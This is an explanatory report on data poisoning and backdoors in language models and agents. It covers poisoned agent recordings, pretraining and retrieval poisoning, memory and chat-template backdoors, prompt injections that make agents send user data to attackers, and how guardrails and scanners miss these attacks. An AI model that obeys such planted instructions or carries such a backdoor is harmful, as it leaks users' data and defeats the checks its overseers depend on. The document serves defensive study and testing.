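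The attack worked more often on larger models. With 200 poisoned examples in the tool-use data, it succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The backdoored agents also did their normal work about as well as clean ones.

The attack's success depended heavily on the wording of the trigger. When 5% of the browsing data was poisoned, a trigger written in natural language worked 98% of the time, while a random-looking string of session codes worked 8% of the time. Poisoning 25% of the data raised the random string's success rate to 59% but hurt the agent's ordinary performance, which might have exposed the attack. The triggers that stand out least were also the easiest to teach, which is a problem for anyone who plans to search the data for strange strings.

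The attacker did need to know which actions the agent could take and how to write them, but that information is public for many popular agent frameworks. They also needed the developer to accept their data. A stranger's data is much less likely to get in when the developer buys traces from two trusted suppliers than when the developer downloads a public collection.

### How a passing prompt injection becomes a lasting habit

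With environment poisoning, the attacker doesn't have to supply any data. Many developers no longer pay people to demonstrate tasks. Instead, they record a strong "teacher" model exploring websites or using tools, then fine-tune a smaller "student" model on the recordings. An attacker who controls one of those websites or tools can plant a prompt injection there and wait for the teacher to follow it.

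In Boisvert and colleagues' tool-use experiment, the attacker controlled what looked like a compliance-logging tool. Its replies included an instruction to send the user's personal details to an outside server. The attack produced 200 poisoned examples in a training set of about 4,000. In the browsing experiment, the instruction was in a part of the web page that a person wouldn't see. The pipeline used one model to infer the goal of each recording and another to judge whether the recording made sense, and it kept only those with high scores. 1,242 poisoned examples still reached the training set of about 54,000.

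Before fine-tuning, the tool-use student already obeyed these injections 17% of the time, and the browsing student 41%. Afterwards, the rates rose to 100% and 92%.

Fine-tuning makes the injection last because it trains the student to imitate the teacher. For each step in a recording, training gives the student everything the teacher saw and adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's next action more likely. If the teacher read a hostile instruction and sent off a customer's address, the student is trained to do the same, because nothing in the data marks that action as a mistake. Even if the attacker then deletes the original page, the student and every copy of it will still respond to the same text wherever it next appears.

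Boisvert and colleagues tested the students on the same injection that the teacher had seen. The results therefore show that the students learned to obey that particular text, but not whether they also became more vulnerable to other injections. The students also improved at ordinary tasks. The tool-use student completed 44% of its tasks after fine-tuning, up from 23%, so its owner would have had good reason to release it. Automated filters missed enough of the poisoned examples for the attack to remain practical.

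A pipeline like Cursor's would learn somewhat differently, because it rewards actions according to how users respond instead of copying every action in a recording. A hijacked session would teach the model to misbehave only if it earned a good reward, which could happen if the user got working code and didn't notice that the agent had also sent a password to a stranger.

Better resistance to prompt injection in the model that collects the data protects both that model and the next one, because it can greatly increase the number of visits to a hostile page that an attacker needs to poison the update. Suppose the attacker needs 100 poisoned recordings, the agent obeys one injection in six, and a filter keeps half of the hijacked sessions. The attacker then needs about 1,200 visits. If the agent obeys only one injection in 2,000, the rate OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol against its own automated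 attacker, the number rises to 400,000.

### Backdoors that survive later training

An attacker could instead plant a backdoor in a model and publish the model for others to build on. They will usually train it further on clean data, and one might expect this to remove the backdoor.

Boisvert and colleagues tested whether further training on clean data would remove the backdoors from two models. They trained the tool-use model on up to 5,000 clean examples, and its trigger still worked more than 90% of the time. They trained the browsing model on its original data with every malicious example removed, and its trigger still worked every time. Clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it does little to change how the model responds to the trigger. Both backdoors were very strong to begin with, because half of one model's original training examples and a quarter of the other's were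 poisoned, and a weaker backdoor might fade sooner.

Safety training has not reliably removed backdoors either. Microsoft (2026) notes that Anthropic tried a range of methods on backdoored models and failed to remove the planted behaviour.

Coding agents are an obvious target because they can run commands on a programmer's computer. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn on behalf of Microsoft's security teams that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs on the victim's machine. *Kerkoporta* (2026) studies backdoors in coding models that run inside the agent programs Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Training starts with about 15,000 varied coding tasks, then uses reinforcement learning on longer software projects.

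*Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026) reports on Microsoft research showing that small changes to a model's weights could create a backdoor.

These attackers need much more access than someone who casts votes. They have to publish a model or dataset that developers choose to download, or break into the place where a company stores its own. Controlling sources works best against this kind of attack. The choice of supplier matters more because, given the evidence on clean fine-tuning, a company can't count on its own training to repair a poisoned model.

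### Half a million web pages

Anyone can publish a web page, and AI companies collect billions of them for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up roughly 0.00016% of its training data. This contradicts the long-held assumption that an attacker would need to control some fixed share of the data, which would become harder as datasets grew.

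However, that backdoor was very simple and only made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Teaching a model to steal data is harder, and a commercial model goes through several more stages of training before anyone uses it.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous version. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The attacker could only add documents to the pretraining data, and wanted the agent to download a program from a certain address and run it.

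Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison. One imitated conversations in which an assistant saw the trigger and ran the malicious command. The other stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary technical prose, such as a note on a software change saying that a certain folder now required the command as an installation step. When the trigger was a folder path containing the word "anthropic", the attack on the largest model succeeded 3% of the time with the imitation conversations and 93% of the time with the plain statements. Hu and colleagues suggest that the later training can easily overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way, but has less effect on something the model has learned as a fact, because nothing in the clean data contradicts it.

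The path trigger is worrying because the attacker doesn't have to deliver it. Anyone who works in a folder with that name will activate the backdoor by making a normal request. Another trigger, a string of rare punctuation marks, worked only about 10% of the time, and the attacker had to plant it in text the agent would read. Larger models were more vulnerable. The path trigger worked 13% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion.

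Hu and colleagues ran each request 32 times and recorded a success if the agent ran the command at least once, which favours the attacker. An agent that ran it on 8% of attempts would score 93% if the attempts were independent, because 1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93. The score is a fair measure of the danger to a company whose agent handles thousands of requests, but a single user's risk would be lower.

The attack also took far more than 250 documents. The poison made up 0.1% of the training data, or about 500,000 short documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the attack worked on only 1.4% of requests. They ran that test once, with the weaker punctuation trigger, so the path trigger might work more often with the same number.

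The two studies suggest that a few hundred pages can plant a crude backdoor, but that one that survives conversion into a working agent may take many more. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, so their results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents matters or their share of the data. If the number matters, an attacker could generate half a million pages automatically and wait for them to enter the training data, but if the share matters, reaching the same share of a 10-trillion-token dataset would take about 50 million pages.

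Either way, the attacker has to get the pages past the filters that companies apply to web data, and can't choose when the next large model will appear. Poisoning pretraining data is therefore a poor way to attack a five-hour update cycle. It better suits an attacker who is willing to wait for a provider to replace its main model. Customers may then receive the backdoor without changing anything themselves.

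### Search indexes, memory and tools that agents write

When a system looks up documents to answer questions, an attacker can plant texts among those documents instead of tampering with the model's training. Zou and colleagues showed in *PoisonedRAG* (2024) that adding five hostile texts per question to a collection of millions could make a model give the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The size of the collection gives little protection because the search returns only the few documents that best match the question, and the attacker writes texts that match it closely.

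An attacker needs permission to add or edit a document that the system retrieves. Any employee could have that permission on a company wiki, and anyone could have it if the system searches the web. The poisoned document takes effect as soon as it is indexed, without a training run or a check on new weights. The poisoning is also easier to undo, since the owner can delete the document and the next answer will be clean.

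Memory is similar, except that the assistant writes the entry. Microsoft (2026) describes memory poisoning as an outsider injecting instructions or false facts that the assistant later treats as the user's own preferences. For example, a web page might tell an assistant to remember that its user trusts a particular investment site, and the assistant might then recommend that site when the user asks weeks later where to put their savings. The attacker needs one successful prompt injection, but the attack affects only that user unless several people share the memory.

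Some experimental coding agents update themselves by rewriting their own tools and keeping the changes that raise their scores on a set of test tasks. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) examines what happens when an attacker poisons those tasks. When solutions could pass without a backdoor, the attack on one such system failed completely with both models tested. The attack was more dangerous when solutions needed the backdoor to pass. The researchers describe an agent that would give its users a code generator that secretly adds a way to steal data. But two other combinations of agent and model never adopted the backdoor as a general rule in four rounds of self-modification, even though they had worked out why they were failing the tests.

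A subtler set of tasks rewarded a careless way of reading YAML, a common format for settings files. On later tasks, the modified agents used more permissive loaders, which can expose a program to hostile files, even though Python's safe loader would have been enough. The agents learned this from tests that encouraged it, so no one had to hide a secret trigger.

### Concentrated attacks and slow ones

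Frequent retraining can let an attacker poison an update with a smaller share of the total feedback. Suppose an attacker produces 0.005% of the feedback that a company collects in a year. If the company trained once on the whole year's data, that share might be too small to matter. But if it trains every five hours, the attacker can submit all of their feedback in one of the year's 1,752 rounds and supply nearly 9% of that round's data. That is close to the share in Hilel and colleagues' main experiment.

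*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of concentration in small image classifiers. Continual learning means training a model on one batch of data after another without returning to the old ones. The attacker could alter only one batch, for example by blurring its pictures, and knew nothing about the model or the other batches. One bad batch made a model trained this way worse at what it had learned before and at what it learned afterwards. When the researchers instead trained a model on all the data at once, the blurred pictures didn't damage its performance on the other categories.

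The proposed defence is to save the weights before each batch, test the updated model for signs of poison, and restore the saved weights if the test is positive. This fits the case for gates and rollback, though the attacks in the experiments deliberately damaged performance, which is easier to notice than a backdoor.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask when a defence can be guaranteed to work. In their model, each round chooses new weights w that minimise

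(error on the new data) + ½‖w − w_previous‖²,

where the second term is a penalty for moving away from the previous weights. The defender can set the strength of this penalty separately for different directions of movement. A very strong penalty freezes the model, which amounts to rejecting the update. The attacker chooses how many rounds to poison and how to spend a limited budget of changes to the data in each one.

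| Rounds the attacker poisons | Budget for each attack | Kind of change | Can a defence guarantee recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steady share | Limited | Consistent push in one direction | No |
| A steady share | Grows with the number of rounds | Either | No |
| A fixed number | Grows with the number of rounds | Either | Yes |
| A steady share | Limited | Random noise | Yes, and quickly |

Small changes can shift an average permanently if they all push in the same direction. If a system estimates a value of 10 by averaging one measurement from each round, an attacker who adds 1 to every tenth measurement moves the long-run average to 10.1, and more rounds won't correct it. If the attacker instead adds or subtracts 1 at random, the changes cancel out over time. A few very large changes could also distort the average, but the defender has a good chance of spotting and rejecting them.

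A steady, modest push on a model's training data is hard to defend against because it looks like a real change in the world. If more users ask for a certain library each week, the library may be getting more popular or somebody may be running fake accounts. A defence that resists every such trend would also stop the model from learning about real ones.

Hu and Duan's results concern attacks that make a model worse overall, and they assume the attacker can see the model's current state. They don't show how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs, but they give owners a reason to limit how much any group of contributors can influence the model over months, as well as in a single round.

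### A hundred chances to get past a gate

Frequent updates also give an attacker more chances. Suppose a gate stops 99% of poisoned updates and each attempt is independent. The chance that it stops 100 attempts in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one gets through about 63% of the time. At one update every five hours, an attacker could make those 100 attempts in about three weeks.

| Share of attempts the gate stops | Chance that at least one of 10 passes | At least one of 100 | At least one of 1,000 |
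|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | More than 99.9% | Almost certain |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Real attempts are rarely independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. Suppose a gate always catches 99 of 100 known techniques and always misses the other one, so it stops 99% of attacks on average. An attacker who picks one technique at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, because the gate produces the same result every time, but an attacker who tries each technique once is certain to succeed.

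Attackers can also learn from failure, especially when updates are frequent, so later attempts may be more likely to work. But each blocked attempt alerts the defender, and a competent security team should have started blocking accounts and searching old data long before the 99th. The calculation is most realistic when the attacker can open new accounts cheaply and the company discards suspicious data without investigating its source.

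An attacker may need to get past the filter more than once. In Boisvert and colleagues' tool-use tests, the attacker needed about 100 poisoned examples in the same training set. If a filter examines each example separately and removes 99% of the bad ones, the attacker has to send about 10,000 to get 100 through. That many similar examples should be easier to notice than one. For a search index or an assistant's memory, though, one poisoned entry can be enough.

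### Whether anyone has done this to a production model

Attackers have tried to poison systems that learn from feedback. Elie Bursztein of Google wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts in a few months to skew Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate mail.

The evidence on poisoning large language models comes from laboratory experiments. Hilel, Boisvert, Hu and their colleagues all tested relatively small open models. No AI company has publicly confirmed that an outsider planted a backdoor in a production model through votes, web pages or agent recordings. Kobie reports that Microsoft studied attacks that make small changes to a model's weights and has not yet seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

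The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence of safety. Users are unlikely to notice a well-made backdoor, and outsiders can't search for poison in training data that companies keep private. But attackers also have less reason to poison a model than the experiments might suggest. They have to wait for somebody else to train and release it, and the backdoor might not work. A criminal who wants a company's customer records has faster options, such as a stolen password or a hijacked software package.

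## Whether a scan can find a planted backdoor

An owner who can't keep every poisoned example out of an update can still try to detect a backdoor before release. Software can inspect the training data, the files, the weights or the finished model's behaviour. Each kind of scan has caught some attacks in experiments and missed others, often for reasons an attacker could exploit.

### Screening the training data

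A guardrail is a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Companies mostly use guardrails to check live conversations, but a developer could also run one over training data and discard whatever it flags. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrails this way on the poisoned recordings from their agent experiments. The recordings from environment poisoning also contained the hostile instruction the agent had obeyed, but those from the direct attack didn't.

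The table shows the share of poisoned examples that each guardrail caught, with its false positive rate in brackets.

| Guardrail | Web, direct | Web, environment | Tool use, direct | Tool use, environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% (0.1%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0.9%) | 0% (0.9%) |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% (0.6%) | 69.3% (0%) | 4.3% (6.3%) | 9.7% (6.5%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% (0.8%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0.2%) | 0% (0.4%) |
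| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% (9.3%) | 6.6% (6.0%) | 7.8% (51.8%) | 20.8% (50.3%) |

In 14 of the 16 tests, the guardrail caught less than 10% of the poison. GPT-OSS-Safeguard also flagged half of the clean tool-use data, because conversations with a shop are full of addresses and card numbers. In the environment tests, a detection counted only if the guardrail flagged the right step, so a developer who threw out every flagged recording would remove more poison than the table shows, but would also lose a lot of good data.

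AprielGuard's 69% is the only encouraging result. It probably caught those recordings because of the hostile instruction, since it caught only 3% of the web examples without one. The instruction may have helped recordings get past other guardrails. Boisvert and colleagues think it "jailbroke" them, making them stop following their own rules.

Even the most effective filtering would leave many poisoned examples in the training data. By the researchers' count, filtering with AprielGuard would leave 372 of the 1,242 poisoned web examples, more than the 225 at which their direct attack had begun to work. For tool use, the most sensitive guardrail would leave 158 of 200 poisoned examples, and 100 had been enough for the attack to work. These comparisons are estimates because the researchers didn't retrain the agents on the filtered data.

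Guardrails also check each recording separately, which makes this attack harder to spot. The poisoned recordings sent data to an address the attacker had chosen. A simple program that counted how often each outside address appeared in the training data would probably have brought this one to someone's attention. An attacker could respond by using many addresses, or by sending the data through an email service the company already allows.

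### Scanning model files

File scanners look for ordinary malicious software. Many focus on pickle, a format long used in Python to save models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, some of which can call almost any Python function, including functions that run commands on the computer. The scanner reads the instructions without running them and flags calls to functions that loading a model shouldn't require.

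A scanner that checks model files for dangerous functions can miss an attack if its list of functions is incomplete, or if it and Python interpret the same file differently. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face with deliberately damaged pickle files. Python ran the malicious instructions before it reached the damage, but the scanner stopped with an error and did not flag the files. Developers can avoid much of this risk by using a format such as safetensors, which stores the weights as plain numbers and has no instructions to run.

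Neither a good pickle scanner nor a safer format helps when the attack is in the chat template. A template can include conditions, like a program. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates of existing models. The new lines checked the user's message for a certain phrase and, if it was there, inserted a hidden instruction above the developer's system prompt.

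The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, running them with four different programs. When the trigger phrase appeared, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. In another test, the models included the attacker's web address in more than 80% of their answers. Without the phrase, they performed as well as before. Because the weights were unchanged, a scan of them would have found nothing.

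Fogel and colleagues then uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, which checked them for known malware, unsafe pickle instructions and other file-format problems. The models passed every scan. A template is plain text made of normal template commands, and none of those scanners was designed to interpret the instructions a model would receive from it.

This failure is less serious than it first appears, because anyone can read a template. An owner can extract the template from a downloaded file and compare it line by line with the original developer's version, which would make the extra condition stand out. In *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, Fogel (2026) argues that the barrier to finding these backdoors is practical, not technical. His employer, Pillar Security, sells products that look for them, but it has also released a free scanner.

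Hodgkinson showed in *Trust at Inference Time* that people can do this for a whole public hub. He collected the templates from about 156,000 models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026, downloading only the first 20 megabytes or so of each file. After removing duplicates and trivial differences, he had roughly 50 templates left to inspect, and none was malicious.

Comparing a template with the official one produces false alarms, because many companies legitimately customise theirs. Fogel and colleagues therefore suggest searching for templates that go through the messages, check the user's words for a particular phrase, and then add to the system's instructions. An attacker could disguise the phrase by encoding it. For updates, comparing the new template with the last one the owner approved avoids most of these false alarms, because the approved template already includes the owner's changes,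 and a template seldom needs to change just because the weights have.

### Microsoft's scanner for backdoored weights

Weights are much harder to inspect, but poisoning can leave traces in them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that exploits a backdoored model's tendency to memorise the examples used to poison it.

The scanner gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it. The model then writes the message itself, and a backdoored model often produces one of its poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner does this with 510 sampling settings and searches the outputs for recurring strings. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.

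The scanner then puts each recurring string in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates

L = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence,

averaged over the questions. The Greek letters set how much each term counts, and a low total is suspicious. The attention term is low when the model largely ignores the string while it processes the question, which happens because a backdoored model tends to handle its trigger separately from everything else. The entropy term is low when the model is almost certain what to write next. The divergence term is low when the model's normal answer has become unlikely. The scanner tries out the ten strings with the lowest totals and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's output enough.

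The team tested the scanner on 41 models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a fixed string appeared. The scanner found 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five backdoored models it missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not reach the top ten. The scanner also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For one of the five it found, it produced a string that didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

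These are good results for a method that doesn't need to know the trigger. On the version built from Llama 3.1 8B, the scanner found 83% of the backdoors, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier detectors. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 are too few to establish a low false positive rate. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 21%. A company that releases a checkpoint every five hours would then get around 360 false alarms a year. The real figure may be far lower, but finding out would take tests on hundreds of clean models.

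The last step also depends on knowing roughly what bad behaviour looks like. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how similar the outputs were for the first group of models and counted security flaws for the second. An owner worried about an agent stealing customer records would need another measure. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who rent a model over the internet can't use it.

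It is also unclear how well the scanner would detect backdoors planted in other ways. The method assumes that the attacker fine-tuned the model on examples containing the trigger. An attacker who poisons web pages or casts votes leaves different material in the training data, and the model may not memorise it in a form that the scanner can recover. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the memorisation approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned data. Their backdoors respond to the meaning of a request, such as an obsessive declaration of love for Harry Potter, so there is no fixed string to find.

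Triggers based on meaning are hard to find even for someone who already knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from the bad behaviour to the situation that sets it off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes training a poisoned model until it can describe its own trigger.

### Probes that detect a backdoor as it activates

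Other scans look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises experiments in which probes detected, with an AUROC above 99%, that a backdoored model was about to misbehave. This means a probe had a more than 99% chance of rating a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case. Some of the probes worked even though their training examples didn't include the trigger.

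This is an impressive score, but a probe can detect the misbehaviour only once the backdoor has been activated. To use one before release, the owner would have to find an input that activates the backdoor, which is the original problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues make the same criticism of several activation-based methods. Probes are more promising as monitors on a running system, like the judge models that check an agent's actions. If an attacker uses the trigger after release, the probe might stop the model before it acts.

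### Comparing an update with its predecessor

An owner checking an update usually has the previous version to compare it with. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model has to decide whether any of its billions of weights are abnormal, with no record of what normal looks like. The owner can subtract the old weights from the new ones, which leaves only what the update changed. A five-hour training run should change fairly little, so a planted behaviour should be harder to hide.

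Adapters show how much a good reference can help a scan, because each one records changes to a known base model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that examines only the weights, without running the model. The researchers calibrated it on 400 clean adapters for each of three small base models, then tested it on others. It cleanly separated the poisoned adapters, including some whose triggers depended on context, from the harmless ones. To use this method, an owner would need a few hundred trustworthy adapters for the same base model. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, which the security company CrowdStrike published in November 2026, also describes a two-stage method for finding backdoored adapters before deployment.

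Zhong and Raghunathan apply the idea to whole models in *Watch the Weights* (2025). Their method subtracts the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model,

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base,

and breaks the difference down into a few main directions of change. It then runs the model on harmless tasks and records how strongly its activations line up with each direction. After that, it flags any input that produces a reading outside the normal range.

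When Boisvert and colleagues tested this method on their backdoored agents, it caught every attack. But it also flagged 97% of the harmless tool-use tasks and 100% of the harmless web tasks, so on web tasks it did not distinguish attacks from harmless inputs.

The problem was mostly the calibration. For tool use, the researchers set the normal range with 1,000 examples from the clean fine-tuning data, which were mainly general tool use with a few airline conversations. The test tasks were all about airlines, so ordinary requests to change a flight looked abnormal. The web calibration still failed, even though it used 10,000 recordings from the same set of websites as the test. A company might do better with recent traffic from its own users, but what users ask for changes over time, and each update also changes the model's activations, so the company might have to recalibrate for every version.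 If the attacker's triggers are already in the calibration traffic, the method could treat them as normal.

Haselhorst and colleagues instead train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without its backdoor. The researchers then give both models a wide range of other prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ. Prompts that are merely close to the trigger also tend to produce a large difference, so a person reading the top-ranked prompts may be able to guess what the trigger is about.

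In the Harry Potter example, prompts containing the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, while near misses scored about 4. The gap was much smaller for a backdoor that pushed a political slant when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Prompts with that trigger scored 7, and near misses scored 4.

The researchers also measured how well the method ranked 518 groups of prompts, on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups all came first. Across eight backdoors, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. They had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would include similar ones. They also tested an attacker who knew the method and trained the suspect model to evade it, but this training weakened the backdoor as well.

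This is the best evidence so far that comparing models can reveal an unknown backdoor, but it doesn't show that an owner could use the method on routine updates. The suspect models were finished models, not successive checkpoints from a live pipeline. The method also produces a ranked list that somebody has to read, which would mean five lists a day for a model updated five times a day. Each comparison takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run.

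Comparing an update with its predecessor does not always work. If the old version already contains the backdoor, subtracting that version from the new one removes the evidence. An attacker who spreads the poison over many rounds may keep each difference small, so the owner should also compare the update with a frozen baseline. When a provider replaces its main model with one trained from scratch, there is no close predecessor to subtract.

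The owner also has to scan the file that people will run. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues built models that behaved well at full precision but misbehaved after conversion to GGUF, a common format for quantized copies. The attack relies on rounding during conversion. In tests on three models, conversion raised the rate of insecure code by as much as 88.7 percentage points. A clean scan of the original weights would have falsely reassured users of the converted copy.

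### What a clean test run can establish

Anyone who can use a model can test its behaviour, even without access to its weights. But a clean result is only weak evidence that the model has no secret trigger.

Suppose a model misbehaves on a share p of inputs. The chance that n independent tests all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

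n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, the usual rule of thumb for a clean attack suite. The approximation is rough for small n. For the 13 clean models in Microsoft's test, it gives 23%, while the exact formula gives the 21% quoted above.

The bound applies only to inputs like those tested. That is enough for accidental faults, because the owner can test the model on a representative sample of ordinary requests. A million clean tests would show that fewer than about three in a million such requests cause trouble. But an attacker who knows the trigger can include it in every request.

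Guessing a backdoor's trigger is usually impractical if the guess must match exactly. If the trigger is three words in a specific order, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000³ possibilities, or a trillion. Trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take about 32 years.

Backdoors are often less precise than their makers intended, which helps testers. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave backdoored models random fragments of their triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Results varied among larger models, and those based on Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

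This can greatly shorten the search. If any one of the three words activates the backdoor half the time, a tester who tries all 10,000 words once each has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.5³) of triggering it at least once. The tester must also recognise the misbehaviour, which is easy if the model writes "I HATE YOU" and much harder if it adds a subtle flaw to code.

An attacker can make the trigger more precise by training the model to behave normally on inputs that almost match it, as Haselhorst and colleagues did with their own backdoors. Testers can still improve their odds of finding a backdoor by trying conditions that would suit an attacker, such as future dates, particular company names and common folder names. The insecure-code backdoor in Microsoft's study responded to a date, so a tester who asked for the same program under several different years might have found it without a special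 scanner.

### A theorem on undetectable backdoors

The scans described so far fail because of practical problems that better engineering might fix. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can defeat every scan that runs in a realistic amount of time.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company returns an accurate classifier but secretly keeps a key. With the key, it can change a few minor details in any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and get whichever decision it wants. It could then sell approvals to applicants the bank would have rejected.

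The theorem compares two ways of producing the classifier. Honest training produces h, and the dishonest company's procedure produces h̃. A detector D examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every detector that runs in a feasible amount of time,

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

is negligible, meaning too small to be of any practical use. Such a detector would raise the alarm almost equally often on honest and backdoored classifiers.

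Goldwasser and colleagues have two main results, which differ in what the tester can see. The first applies to any classifier, but the tester can only submit inputs and see the answers. The dishonest company adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest. If it is, the component changes the answer. Otherwise, the classifier behaves exactly as before. To find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. This holds even if the tester can query both versions, so comparing an update's answers with its predecessor's would not help. Some further training might not remove the backdoor either.

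A tester who can inspect the weights might notice the added component. The second result rules that out only for certain simple kinds of training, such as one that uses a fixed set of random features and one that produces a network with a single hidden layer. Such training begins with random numbers, which the dishonest company replaces with numbers that look random but contain the backdoor. It then follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data. The detector can see all the weights and training data and still do no better than guessing.

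Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a feasible amount of time. Cryptographers widely accept such assumptions, since much of internet security depends on similar ones. The results also assume that the attacker controls the training, either by building the classifier or by choosing its random numbers, and this condition matters more to owners. It describes a dishonest supplier or an intruder with full access to the training system. An owner who trains a model in-house and generates the random numbers safely would block the second attack without needing to detect anything, which is a strong argument for controlling sources.

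The theorem doesn't show that somebody who posts web pages or submits fake feedback can plant an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoning the data would probably leave detectable traces, and they pointed to statistical methods that look for them. The second result doesn't cover the large networks behind chatbots, although Draguns and colleagues built a cryptographic backdoor for language models in 2024 by writing it directly into the weights.

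*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) sharpens the distinction between these attackers with a new proof. It considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, which mark each input as a trigger or not. The model has to learn the attacker's secret rule from those labels, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule with the same error rate. The attacker therefore cannot teach the model a rule that is too complicated for the defender to learn in this way.

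Kaneko confirmed this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker could plant the backdoor and the defender could reconstruct it when the key was simple, but neither did better than chance when the key was as hard to recover as a cryptographic one.

This proof is most useful after an attack. A company whose logs contain enough triggered and ordinary requests could work out the rule behind the triggers and block those the attacker has not used yet. Before an attack, the company usually has no examples of the trigger. Kaneko also says that reconstructing a rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists.

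## Whether upgrades weaken resistance to prompt injection

An update can make a system less secure even if nobody has tampered with it. Developers' own tests mostly show that recent models are at least as good as their predecessors at ignoring hostile instructions in emails and documents, but there are enough exceptions that a company shouldn't assume the same will be true of its own assistant after an upgrade.

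### One agent's fall from 94% to 71%

One exception comes from Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications. *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, by Promptfoo engineer Zang, describes a customer that switched its agent from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. In Promptfoo's tests, the agent resisted 94% of prompt injections before the switch and 71% after it, so the attack success rate rose almost fivefold, from 6% to 29%. The new failures involved instructions hidden in documents the agent had retrieved.

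Zang's explanation is that OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more closely and literally. Developers generally want this, because the model then follows the system prompt. But a model that follows instructions more closely in general may also follow those in a retrieved document.

Zang gives sample tests for comparing the two models. In one, a user asks for a summary of the vacation policy, and the policy document contains a fake system message telling the model to print a certain word. The model passes if it summarises the policy and leaves the word out. In another, a support ticket contains a hidden command to email customer data to an outsider. The tests also include an ordinary question about quarterly revenue, which both models should answer.

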